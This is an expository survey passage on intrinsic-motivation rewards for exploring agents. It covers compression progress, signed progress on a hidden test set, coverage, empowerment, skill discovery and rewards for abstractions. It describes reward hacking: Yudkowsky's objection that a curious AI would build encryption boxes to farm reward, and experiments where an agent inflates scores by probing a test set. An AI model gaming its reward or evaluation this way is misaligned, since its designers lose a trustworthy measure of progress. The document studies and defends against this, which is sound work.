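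Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this rule fits everything in nature. In living things and the weather, one can keep finding new regularities at different scales, so a long history of discoveries might matter more than one recent gap without any. On the rule-driven screen, an agent using their rule would lose interest if it noticed the 64-frame cycle and then found nothing for a long time. That would be sensible if the frames were random apart from the repetition, but here the agent would miss the rule that generates them.

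### The encryption objection

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal for an AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the talk that he cared about the change in the number of bits as the learner improved. He expected this goal to lead an AI towards science and art.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the question session that such an AI would instead build devices that encrypt very regular data with a random key and then reveal the key.

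Suppose a box encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key and shows the result to the agent. Without the key, the data look like coin flips, so the agent needs a million bits to store them. The box then displays the key, and the agent only has to store the key, a decryption program and the fact that the original was a million zeros. If these take less than 4,000 bits, the agent has saved more than 996,000, about ten times as much as it could earn from 1,000 frames of the rule-driven screen. The box then picks a new key and starts again.

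The reward correctly measures the compression in each round, but the agent created the disorder itself, and each key helps only with data that nobody needed. The agent also has no reason to stop. Its total reward is the number of bits its data took when they first arrived minus the number they take at the end, apart from a small correction for the size of the starting model. Coin flips add the same amount to both numbers, so they earn nothing. Encrypted zeros take a million bits on arrival and almost none at the end, and the agent can keep producing more.

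In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks analyses a similar objection, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A generator turns a random seed of $n$ bits into $2^n$ bits that look random, and the agent later sees the seed. Looks points out that the objection fails for an agent with unlimited computing time. Such an agent could store the first $n$ bits or so, along with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces them. This takes only about $n$ bits, so seeing the seed saves nothing.

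Schmidhuber also proposed a measure that takes computing time into account:

$$C(p, h) = \text{length of } p + \log_2(\text{running time of } p)$$

Saving one bit is then worth as much as halving the running time. Looks estimates that the seed would save at most about $\log n$ bits by this measure. Producing $2^n$ bits takes about $2^n$ steps even with the seed, and trying every seed takes only about $n$ times as long. The key to the encryption box would save more, because the box's output is short compared with the number of possible keys. Decrypting a million bits with the key takes roughly $2^{20}$ steps. Trying all $2^{128}$ keys takes roughly $2^{135}$ steps, if each test needs about 128. The key would be worth about 115 bits to an ideal compressor, which is far less than a million but enough to make the box worth using repeatedly.

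A real agent would gain even more reward from it, because no computer can try $2^{128}$ keys and the agent would have to store the full million bits until the box revealed the key. Looks acknowledges that compression progress was meant for this kind of limited agent. He suggests weighting data differently, with no weight for pseudorandom sequences and more for data such as books and faces. This would work if the weights were right, but the designer would have to decide in advance what is worth understanding, which a curiosity reward was supposed to avoid.

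Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing the problem, but Schmidhuber does not answer Yudkowsky's objection in his 2010 survey of his theory. At most, he acknowledges there that curiosity can do harm in some environments and assumes that the real world is "benign enough". But the objection applies even in a benign world, because the agent could build the boxes itself.

### Progress on a hidden test set

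One way to prevent this is to measure progress on data the agent can't choose. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, proved how much this helps. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being reliable once it becomes a target.) They use a fixed test set that the agent can't see, alter or train on. Let $E_t$ be the model's average loss on this set after training step $t$, measured for instance in bits per frame. The reward is the *signed* fall in loss, which means that the agent also loses reward when the model gets worse:

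$$r_t = E_{t-1} - E_t$$

Over $T$ steps, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (E_0 - E_1) + (E_1 - E_2) + \dots + (E_{T-1} - E_T) = E_0 - E_T$$

If the loss on frames from the rule-driven screen goes from 100 bits to 60, back up to 80 and then down to 0, the rewards are 40, −20 and 80. They add up to 100, the net improvement. If the loss starts at $E_0$ and the lowest loss any model can reach is $E_{\min}$, the total reward can never exceed $E_0 - E_{\min}$. For coin flips, $E_0$ and $E_{\min}$ are both 100 bits per frame, so the total is zero. Revealing the keys to encrypted data also gives no reward, unless the test set contains such data.

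A real test set is only a sample, so the measured loss may be wrong. If it is never off by more than $\Delta$ for any model the agent could reach, the total reward overstates the real improvement by at most $2\Delta$, because the starting loss could be too high by $\Delta$ and the final loss too low by $\Delta$. The errors in between cancel out, so this limit doesn't grow with the length of the run. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, $\Delta$ was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the test set's size.

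#### How the guarantee fails

All this depends on counting losses as well as gains. If the agent ignores losses in the example above, it earns 120 bits instead of 100. It can also keep switching between 60 and 80 bits, earning 20 each time it relearns what it has forgotten. Mittal and Gupta tested this with a model that cycled between better and worse states. When losses were ignored, its total reward was 1.417, although its performance had fallen by 0.072.

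The test data also have to stay the same. The model's progress on data the agent had selected totaled between 29.0 and 30.0, but its improvement on the hidden test set was only 0.72 to 0.74, so the reward overstated the improvement about 40-fold. Because each reward used different data, one step's final loss was no longer the next step's starting loss, and the terms didn't cancel. This could happen even if each measurement on the selected data was correct.

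The test set must also stay hidden. A model that trained directly on a test set of 24 examples appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on new examples. Seeing only the scores can also be enough to exploit the test. In another experiment, an attacker that saw only its scores on a test set of 200 examples used 8,000 attempts to find changes that raised them. In all 20 runs, the apparent improvement exceeded the real one by more than the $2\Delta$ limit of 1.64, and by 3.24 on average. Rounding the scores or using a fresh sample from the test set each time kept this gap below the limit.

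A hidden test set also removes some of the freedom that made curiosity attractive, because the designer has to decide what it contains and the agent gets no reward for discoveries that don't improve its score on it. The reward stops once the model has learned what the test set can measure, which matters for whether such a reward could turn a narrow system into a general one.

#### A small gain over uniform sampling

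Mittal and Gupta compared their reward with others on 32 kinds of coloured-grid puzzle. In 24 of them, the model had to learn a rule for transforming one grid into another. The other eight were random. A scheduler used each reward to decide which kind of puzzle the model should practise next, for 5,000 training steps. An *oracle* that already knew which puzzles were learnable provided an upper reference point. The results are averages over 20 runs:

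| Method | Accuracy | Training spent on random puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Signed progress on the hidden test set | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Oracle | 0.391 | 0% |

Signed progress clearly beat prediction error, which led the model to spend half its training on noise. But signed progress beat uniform sampling by only 0.011, or about one percentage point, partly because there was little to gain. Even the oracle beat uniform sampling by only 0.015, so signed progress achieved nearly three quarters of the possible improvement. A world where only a few things are learnable would be a harder test.

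Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead in accuracy is narrow, and think the difference in time spent on random puzzles is more robust. That difference is convincing when signed progress is compared with prediction error, but signed progress spent only about three percentage points less time on random puzzles than uniform sampling did. The intrinsic curiosity module spent even less time on them and still had the second-lowest accuracy, so avoiding random puzzles isn't enough if the model practises the wrong learnable ones.

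## Curiosity compared with coverage and control

An agent can also explore without any reward for learning. A *coverage reward* encourages it to spread its visits evenly over the states it can reach, including those it already understands. A *control reward* encourages it to seek situations where its own actions determine what happens next. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare these two kinds of reward with curiosity.

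### Coverage

Researchers usually measure coverage by the entropy of an agent's visits. If $p(s)$ is the share of visits that go to state $s$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four states. If it spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is only 0.24 bits.

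*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) shows that one kind of novelty reward leads to even coverage. Each visit to state $s$ gives a reward of $-\log_2 p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the state's share of all visits. In the long run the average reward per visit is $H$, the entropy of the visit distribution, so an agent that hardly discounts the future does best by visiting all states about equally often. Unlike a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, this reward doesn't fade as visits accumulate, because it depends on a state's share of the visits. A room with a quarter of the visits always gives 2 bits, and one with 1% gives 6.6. Even coverage also keeps the time between visits short, which helps if something valuable could appear anywhere later.

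When observations are images, the agent can't just count visits, so it estimates how crowded each region of its experience is. In APT, a method that Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, a network turns each state into a list of numbers, and the reward grows with the distance to the most similar states in memory. A large distance means the agent has rarely been anywhere similar.

As with novelty bonuses, the result depends heavily on which states count as the same. In the room with three screens, an agent that treats every frame as a separate state gets the highest entropy from watching the coin flips, because those frames never repeat. If it records only which screen it picked, it spends a third of its time on each, including the rule-driven screen, but learning the rule doesn't change its reward.

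### Empowerment

The best-known control reward is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about from its current state. Imagine that the agent sends messages through its choice of action to someone who sees only the next state. Empowerment is the *channel capacity*, the largest average number of bits it could send per action:

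$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the next state, and $I$ is the *mutual information* between them. The first term in the brackets is the observer's uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing between the actions, so a useless extra action can't lower the result.

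An agent in a room with four exits has four actions, each of which reliably leads through a different exit. If the agent uses all four actions equally, the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits, and knowing the action removes all of it. The empowerment is therefore 2 bits. In a corridor where the agent can only go forward or back, the empowerment is 1 bit.

Suppose the floor of the room is slippery, so that each action works 70% of the time and otherwise sends the agent through one of the other three exits at random. Knowing the action then leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the exit, so empowerment drops to 0.64 bits, less than in the corridor. If every action leads to a random exit, empowerment is zero, although the outcomes are as varied as before. The agent therefore gets no reward for random outcomes it can't influence, so a television showing static doesn't attract it.

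But empowerment rewards an agent for having options, whether or not it tries them. An agent that knew how to stay in the four-exit room could receive 2 bits at every step and never go further. In the room with three screens, the choice of screen is worth $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits at every step, whatever the agent watches, so empowerment gives it no reason to learn the rule.

The agent also needs an accurate model of what its actions do. The agents in the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues are initialized to treat an untried action as equally likely to lead to any state. All untried actions then have the same predicted outcomes, so an unexplored room appears to offer no control, and the agent stays away from it. Earlier work on empowerment mostly avoided this problem by giving the agent an accurate model from the start.

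### Skills and self-chosen goals

*Skill discovery* applies the same idea to longer stretches of behaviour. The agent draws a label $z$ at random and follows a policy that takes the label as an input. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the label from the states the agent reaches. In a widely used method called DIAYN, the reward is

$$r_{\text{int}} = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

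where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. With 50 equally likely labels, the agent earns $\ln 50 = 3.9$ nats when the discriminator is certain and right, and nothing when it can only guess at random. The agent therefore learns a recognisably different behaviour for each label. The formula doesn't require these behaviours to be useful, though. Fifty slightly different ways of standing still would earn the full reward if the discriminator could tell them apart.

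An agent can aim for more specific outcomes if it sets itself goals. Researchers call an agent *autotelic* if it generates its own goals and learns to achieve them. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues built one called CARL, which experiments on a simulated world called Lenia (*The Artificial Experimentalist*, 2026).

Lenia is a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, every cell takes a weighted sum of the values around it. If the sum is close to a set value, the cell's value rises by up to 0.1; otherwise it falls by up to 0.1. Under some versions of this rule, stable patterns called *solitons* form and glide across the grid, but they are hard to control. Random changes to one well-known soliton can turn it, dissolve it, make it grow until it fills the grid, or transform it into a different stable pattern.

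CARL picks a goal at the start of each episode, and its reward depends on that goal. At every step it observes the grid and raises or lowers the values of some cells in a small area, then Lenia's rule updates the whole grid. Cvjetko and colleagues report that CARL created stable solitons under many versions of the rule, and did so more often than simple hand-designed strategies. It also learned to change a soliton's direction with only a few interventions. People could then guide a soliton through a maze by giving directions, which CARL turned into changes to individual cells. The trained agents also worked under some rules that were not used in training.

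Practising many goals therefore produced skills that people could use directly, which curiosity alone doesn't guarantee. But CARL can only choose goals that its goal generator can produce. In these experiments the goals were about stable patterns and the direction they move in, so the agent explored a kind of phenomenon its designers already considered interesting.

### The best reward depends on the aim

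Gruaz and colleagues compared six rewards in small random worlds, most of them with 100 states arranged in rooms and corridors. Some worlds had a "sink" room that the agent kept ending up in because many one-way connections led there. Others had a "source" room with many exits to distant places, or a room where actions had random results. The six rewards were novelty, information gain, empowerment, surprise (a reward for transitions that were improbable under the agent's model), a version of surprise that also favours varied actions, and a reward for reaching isolated places.

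They judged the agents by three possible aims of exploration, then checked each aim with a related task. Across 135 types of world, the best single rewards on average were:

| Aim of exploration | Best single reward | Related task |
|---|---|---|
| Visit every state at least once | Information gain | Find a reward that was there from the start |
| Learn an accurate model | Information gain | Reach a reward that appears after 2,000 steps at an announced location |
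| Visit all states equally often | Novelty | Find a reward that appears after 2,000 steps without notice |

Results differed widely between worlds, which the averages don't show. In one experiment, 96 states formed either a straight line or a branching tree, and many one-way connections led back to a sink. In the line, novelty was one of the best rewards for finding every state, because agents that tried to test every action kept falling into the sink. In the tree, novelty was one of the worst, because the agent sometimes took a known route to a rarely visited state instead of an action it had never tried, and so missed whole branches.

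Empowerment did badly in every type of world. But when the researchers gave the agent a perfect model, it spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options. Its poor exploration came mainly from lacking an accurate model of what its actions did.

An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best result for every aim and type of world. This is good evidence that the two rewards complement each other, at least when the agent can list its states, remembers everything and plans with its whole model. The study doesn't show how well the mix works with images, where the agent has to learn what counts as a state.

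### When the agent has to learn its states

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested this difference in *From Curiosity to Competence*. One agent used a table of positions and directions, and the other, a DreamerV3 agent, learned latent states from images. Both explored a grid world with walls, slippery ice, and lava that ended the episode.

The table-based agent discovered the most states when it sought information gain, but it often slipped from the ice into the lava and died. When it sought empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards together worked better than either alone, measured by discoveries per death. With both rewards, the agent explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movements there.

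The results changed when the agent had to learn its own state representation. A Dreamer agent with a novelty reward saw the least variety because its latent states kept changing slightly as the world model trained. Familiar places kept counting as new, so the agent earned rewards without going anywhere. With an empowerment reward, the agent explored the corner where it started but never got through the narrow exit.

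Mantiuk and colleagues also trained Dreamer agents in four simpler kinds of world and tested them on a task in new layouts. Agents trained with novelty or information gain did better in predictable worlds, while those trained with empowerment did better where objects moved at random. In predictable worlds, the empowerment agent settled in open areas far from walls, which the researchers call a "comfort zone". Where walls or obstacles could move, it had to keep moving to preserve its options. Combining information gain and empowerment generally worked at least as well as either reward alone.

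The Dreamer agent that sought information gain became fixated on randomly moving walls. This is weaker evidence against information gain than it seems, because the agent's reward, latent-state divergence, measures what it learns about the present state rather than about the environment's rules. A wall that moves at random always gives the agent something new to learn about the present state, so the reward never fades. Using an ensemble, as Plan2Explore does, might have avoided the problem.

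### Twenty-four rewards in one Dreamer framework

The broadest comparison is the November 2026 study by Keller and colleagues, which tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same Dreamer framework. They class nine as curiosity, four as coverage (which they call entropy) and eleven as control (which they call competency). Their curiosity family includes random network distillation and Never Give Up, which both reward novelty. A good result for the family is therefore not always evidence for rewarding what the agent learns about how the world works.

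They also varied how the world model learns from observations. DreamerV3 reconstructs each observation, NE-Dreamer predicts a compressed description of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches its latent state to a compressed description of the current observation.

The agents explored in four settings:

- **Body control.** Agents explored for a million steps before being scored on 25 simulated tasks. They received measurements such as joint positions instead of images.
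- **Walker.** A two-legged body explored for a million steps in the environment of a standing task. The researchers then tested whether the resulting world model was also good enough to train policies for walking and running.
- **RoboKitchen.** A robot arm explored a kitchen for a million steps, and the tests included moving a kettle, using a light switch and sliding a cabinet open.
- **Craftax Classic.** Agents explored this survival game from images for five million steps.

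#### Without practice on the task

In the zero-shot tests, many rewards produced agents that matched task-trained agents in body control, but in Craftax none got beyond 51% of the task-trained agents' level. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to Craftax itself, where an agent has to remember what it has found and combine several discoveries over a long time. The use of images doesn't fully explain the gap, because agents also did well at the Walker tasks when they had only images.

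Curiosity rewards were the strongest family in both body control and Craftax. In Craftax, many coverage and control rewards that had beaten random exploration in body control no longer helped. Control rewards also did much worse in the Walker tests when the agents received only images.

To summarise six of the tests, the researchers ranked all 24 rewards in each test on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). They then averaged the scores of the four best rewards in each family, using the type of world model that suited that family best. Curiosity scored 83, coverage 65 and control 53. This method favours curiosity over coverage, because curiosity's four rewards were the best of nine, while coverage had only four in total. Control scored lowest even though its four were the best of eleven.

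However, the tests may understate the value of control. Several of the empowerment rewards were rough approximations that measured control only one step ahead, and some left out the search for the best way of choosing actions, which the definition of empowerment requires. The main product of skill discovery is the skills themselves, but the task policies couldn't use them, so skill discovery could help only through the experience it collected. An agent that combined its skills to solve a new task might do considerably better.

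#### With some practice

For the few-shot tests, the researchers kept the world model and stored experience but replaced the task policy with an untrained one. The new policy trained briefly on simulated experience from the world model before the agent practised running for 200,000 steps or played Craftax for 500,000.

Never Give Up, combined with DreamerV3, did best in Craftax, scoring 15.8 compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch and practised equally long. The agent without exploration needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, roughly six times as much practice. But the curious agent had also explored for five million steps, so it used more experience in total. Exploration would save experience only if the same world model served several tasks.

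Never Give Up may suit Craftax because its episodic memory makes up for a weakness of Dreamer, whose recurrent summary has to preserve information over many steps.

Complicated rewards often did no better than simple ones. The table shows some average improvements over starting from scratch, as a percentage of the task-trained agent's score. Each average covers nine combinations of task, observation type and world model.

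| Reward | Family in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Coverage | +25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | +23.8% |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | +20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Curiosity | +19.8% |
| Simple prediction error | Curiosity | +17.7% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | Curiosity | +12.8% |
| Variant of APT | Coverage | −1.7% |

The best and worst rewards in this table are both coverage rewards. Both measure the distance to similar states in memory, but Proto-RL learns to describe states by grouping similar ones around learned prototypes, while this variant of APT trains its descriptions to make the distances larger. Differences within a family of rewards can therefore matter more than the choice of family.

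More training in imagination didn't always help either. In the Walker test with images, it improved performance before and after practice. In Craftax, moderate amounts raised the initial score but made the agent worse at learning from later practice. Keller and colleagues suggest that the world model was accurate about familiar parts of the game but poor at predicting what it took to get further. A policy that trained longer in this model became more closely fitted to the parts the model already predicted well.

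#### How far the transfer went

All these tests measure transfer to conditions similar to those in training. Standing, walking and running use the same body and the same physics. The kitchen tasks use the same arm in the same workspace, and even so the results were uneven. None of the 24 rewards led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL ever succeeded with one of the burners, 20% of the time. In Craftax, the agents explored the same game they were later tested on. Mantiuk and colleagues' new layouts also closely resembled the training worlds.

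These experiments can show which reward leads an agent to collect better experience for learning related tasks in a particular world, but not whether an agent that has explored Craftax would learn a different game faster, or whether exploring a simulated kitchen would help a robot in a real one.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

If people explore well, their behavior might suggest better rewards for agents. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 young adults with reinforcement learning agents in Crafter, the game that Craftax Classic reimplements. The people watched a short video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes with no score or stated aim. On average, the children took over 1,300 actions and the adults over 2,700.

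Each agent ran for a million steps. One type received APT's coverage reward, and another received NovelD's, which uses random network distillation to reward steps from familiar into unfamiliar territory. A third was rewarded directly for the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and a fourth acted at random. The researchers measured progress by these achievements and the share of the map visited.

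Adults got further than the curiosity and coverage agents on every measure. Children did about as well as the NovelD agents but saw more of the map. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side, because the agents had far more time, while the people already knew what trees and axes were and most had played Minecraft at least once. To reduce the people's advantage, the researchers gave the agents labels for the objects in view instead of images.

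They then calculated three quantities for every player:

- **Entropy**, from how evenly the player's visits were spread over different states.
- **Information gain**, from how often the player had tried each action in each state. The first try counts for $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and the tenth for about 0.1. This measures the novelty of actions and not a change in beliefs, so it is only a rough stand-in for information gain.
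- **Empowerment**, from how reliably different actions had led to different results in the player's own experience, added up over all states.

In adults, entropy, information gain and empowerment were all associated with more achievements. In children, the association was consistent for entropy and empowerment but weaker for information gain. The 2025 preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had reported consistent associations only for entropy and empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may know less about which actions are likely to work, so they try many that have no effect.

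These correlations don't show that people are seeking entropy or empowerment. They may come partly from how the study measured things. The description of a state includes the player's inventory, so making a new tool both counts as an achievement and leads to a new state. Empowerment is added up over states, so a player who gets further also has more states that can add to the total. The study didn't include an agent with an empowerment reward, because calculating the reward would have taken too much computation, so it can't show whether such a reward would produce better exploration.

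The APT agents illustrate how much the description of states matters. They trained on a coverage reward but had lower entropy than the other trained agents. The researchers measured entropy over a short description that included what was in front of the player and what the player carried. APT used the full set of labels, where a slightly different arrangement of trees can look like a new state, so the agents may have spent their time on variety that the short description left out.

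Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest combining the two, with coverage guiding exploration early on and control guiding it later. This is plausible, but the pattern doesn't show that people's motives changed as they played, because it appeared in all groups, including agents with no reward for control.

The researchers also recorded what people said to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing meat or wanting to reach a tree, made much more progress (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions showed no such link, and neither did stating goals among adults. The result is tentative because the sample was so small, and the more capable or motivated children may have talked more about their goals. It fits the idea behind agents such as CARL, which set their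 own goals, but the study didn't include any agents of this kind.

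## Rewarding a new abstraction instead of a new state

The APT agents in Crafter may have wasted much of their time because a slightly different arrangement of trees counted as a new state. They lacked an abstraction that ignored such details. Most of the rewards discussed so far depend on how the agent describes its situation, but don't reward it for finding a better description.

### Grouping states and grouping steps

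A *state abstraction* is a function $\phi$ that sorts states into groups and treats each group as a single abstract state, so that each state $s$ has an abstract state $\phi(s)$. There are far fewer abstract states than states. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that if the grouping loses no relevant information, their guarantees for certain exploring agents depend on the number of groups instead of the number of states. A faulty grouping adds a further loss.

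The strictest common standard for a good grouping is *bisimulation*. In the definition given by *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states $s$ and $s'$ can share a group only if every action $a$ brings the same reward in both, and the same probability of moving into each group $C$:

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \qquad \Pr(C \mid s,a) = \Pr(C \mid s',a)$$

An abstraction should group two rooms that differ only in the colour of their light if the colour affects nothing. If a red light means that the door is locked, the abstraction must keep the rooms separate, because trying the door leads to different results.

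*Temporal abstraction* groups steps instead of states. Its usual building block is the *option*, a learned skill that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised in 1999. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy for acting, and a condition for stopping. For example, the option "walk to the door" can start anywhere in the room and stops at the door. An agent can choose an option much as it chooses a single action, and a plan made of options needs far fewer decisions than one made of single actions.

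The two kinds of abstraction affect each other. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, give the example of driving to a grocery store. A driver who plans in short skills such as "turn left" has to consider the current lane. A driver with a single skill for reaching the store can plan with only a rough location in the city, because the skill handles lanes and speed. Huang and colleagues prove that a grouping of states that works for a set of skills also works for sequences of those skills. Chaining skills into longer ones therefore never requires a finer description of the state, and may allow a coarser one. In their navigation tests, the planner needed fewer bits to describe a state as its skills became longer.

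### A hundred doors

Suppose an agent opens the same kind of door in a hundred rooms, each with different lighting. If it counts whole images, every open door is a new state, and a count bonus with $\beta = 1$ adds up to 100. But the agent has only one idea to learn, that these doors open.

If the agent instead records only whether a door is open, it receives $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th open door, or about 18.6 in total for all hundred. So the better description brings less reward. An agent that could choose its own description to maximise novelty would pick one in which nothing ever looked familiar.

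"Rewarding new abstractions" can refer to three different proposals, which would reward different things in this example:

| Proposal | What earns the reward | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measure novelty within an abstraction | Opening the first few doors, whatever the lighting | The abstraction omits something important, and the reward doesn't correct it |
| Reward the forming of an abstraction | Working out what the hundred scenes have in common | The agent collects concepts that have no use |
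| Reward an abstraction for its later use | Using the idea of an open door to solve a task in a new building | The tests don't include the tasks where the concept would help |

### Novelty within an abstraction

The first proposal keeps the novelty bonus and changes only what it measures. In *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020), a network learns to place states with similar dynamics close together. The reward for a state is its average distance from the nearest states the agent has already visited.

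Language can also provide the abstraction. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, point out that two kitchens with differently coloured appliances look different but aren't really new. Their agents played small grid games that describe events in short messages. One agent received the usual NovelD bonus plus a second bonus for new messages:

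$$r_{\text{message}} = \max\big(N(\ell_t) - \alpha N(\ell_{t-1}),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the current message, $N$ is its novelty according to random network distillation, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The agent gets this bonus only the first time a message appears in an episode. If every open door produces the same message, the lighting doesn't affect the bonus.

Mu and colleagues added language to two exploration methods and tested them on 13 tasks. The language versions did 47% to 85% better than the originals. Rewarding only new messages worked less well than combining that reward with the ordinary bonus, probably because messages can be rare and the ordinary bonus helps the agent reach them.

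The games supplied messages that were always true, so the agent didn't have to discover the abstraction. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam et al., 2022) removed the need for such messages in 3D worlds by measuring novelty with models already trained on captioned images. This also improved performance. But people had written the captions, so they had in effect decided which differences were worth mentioning.

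An abstraction based on the task has a different problem, which is that it can leave the agent nothing to explore. Bisimulation compares rewards, so if the agent has never received one, all states can go into the same group, because every reward is zero and every action leads back to that group. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, work with a version that measures distances between states instead of grouping them. The largest possible distance is proportional to the largest difference in reward, so it is also zero when all rewards are equal.

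Their solution is to compare random draws from a learned reward predictor instead of the actual rewards. The draws always have some spread, which keeps the distances above zero, and their agent explored better than earlier methods in robot-arm and maze tasks. But the agent can't use random spread to identify which unrewarded states differ in important ways. For that, it needs the learned transitions or rewards it finds later.

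### Rewarding the forming of an abstraction

The second proposal rewards the agent for finding a better description of its past experience. Compression progress already does this, since the reward is the number of bits that a new abstraction saves in storing that experience. In the example, the agent could store one description of an open door and a short note on the lighting in each room. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent will ever need to open another door.

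Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose a reward based on the future instead. They argue that the usual curiosity rewards still tie an agent to its current surroundings, and apply the idea of empowerment to the agent's own knowledge. The agent keeps a library $Z$ of concepts, which it can edit by adding, combining or changing them. *Representational empowerment* measures how many different libraries $Z'$ it can reliably produce through a sequence of edits $\omega$:

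$$\text{RepEmp}(Z) = \max_{p(\omega)} \big[ H(Z' \mid Z) - H(Z' \mid Z, \omega) \big]$$

This is the formula for ordinary empowerment, with edits in place of actions and libraries in place of states.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns melodies. It has one program that raises the pitch and another that lowers it, and replaces both with a general program that takes the direction as an input. It can also combine a program that repeats notes with one that plays broken chords to produce repeated broken chords. A huge program that could generate any melody would score badly if small edits changed its output unpredictably.

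But a library can be easy to edit without being useful. If an agent can independently add or remove ten worthless concepts, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible libraries, or 10 bits of representational empowerment. The measure needs to discount differences between libraries that don't affect what the agent can do.

### Rewarding an abstraction for its use

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, make this correction by counting only differences in which goals the agent can achieve. Their system has two parts. A *curator* proposes concepts and plans with them, and an *actor* carries out the plans and returns the results. When there are too many possible concepts and goals to list, the curator scores a concept $\sigma$ on a sample of goals:

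$$V(\sigma) = q(\sigma) \sum_{g} \big[ p(g \mid M \cup \{\sigma\}) - p(g \mid M) \big] - \lambda c_\sigma$$

Here $M$ is the agent's current model, and $p(g \mid M)$ is how often the agent achieves goal $g$ when it plans with that model. The sum covers goals that the agent can't currently achieve but might be able to with the concept. The factor $q(\sigma)$ estimates whether the concept is valid, and $\lambda c_\sigma$ is the penalty for keeping it.

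Suppose two concepts each have $q = 0.9$ and a penalty of 0.3. "Get the key, then go on" raises the success rate on each of three goals from 0 to 0.6, so it scores $0.9 \times 1.8 - 0.3 = 1.32$ and the curator keeps it. "Pick up the object at position (4, 2)" raises the success rate on one goal from 0 to 0.3. It scores $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.3 = -0.03$, so the curator discards it, even though it sometimes works.

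Dai and colleagues tested the curator in two kinds of grid world, BabyAI and a version of Zelda, with a language model proposing the concepts. After training, they froze the library and tested it in new environments. The curator succeeded in 47% of attempts in BabyAI and 48% in Zelda, while a version that kept every reliable proposal succeeded in only 3% and 6%. Choosing which proposals to discard therefore made a large difference. The averages come from three runs, and Dai and colleagues call the results preliminary.

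They also tested the idea without a language model. Simulated agents had to discover which properties of some flasks affected which others, and could observe them in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. On new tasks, agents that chose the level of detail by representational empowerment scored 0.703 out of 1 for recovering the true causes. The score fell to 0.425 when they chose it by information gain and to 0.376 when they chose it at random. Randomizing the choice of experiments, rather than the level of detail, reduced the score only to 0.507, so in this setting the choice of detail mattered more than the choice of experiments.

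In a version for people, 70 participants chose medium detail more often over time, which was enough for the goals without adding too much noise. Representational empowerment predicted their choice of detail better than the alternatives did. Participants who used medium detail more tended to achieve more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

The curator's main weakness appeared in a BabyAI environment that required putting one object next to another, and a third next to a fourth. Every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model had proposed practice goals only about single objects or the agent itself, so a concept such as "next to" could not earn any points. A score for future use therefore depends on how well the sampled goals represent future ones.

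This score also determines only which concepts an agent keeps. The agent would still need a reason to act in ways that produce the experiences new concepts come from.

### Turning a spike in novelty into a skill

In September 2026, Bagaria and colleagues combined exploration for novelty with a procedure for forming abstractions. Most agents that learn a skill for returning to an interesting situation try to recreate the whole state, a weakness they call *state-reaching*. Someone who has just balanced on a bicycle for the first time, by contrast, tries to repeat the speed and balance, not the colour of their T-shirt. A robot that has to recreate everything would need a different skill for picking up a cup each time the other objects on the table moved.

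Their agent instead works out which part of the scene was new, and learns a skill for bringing about only that part:

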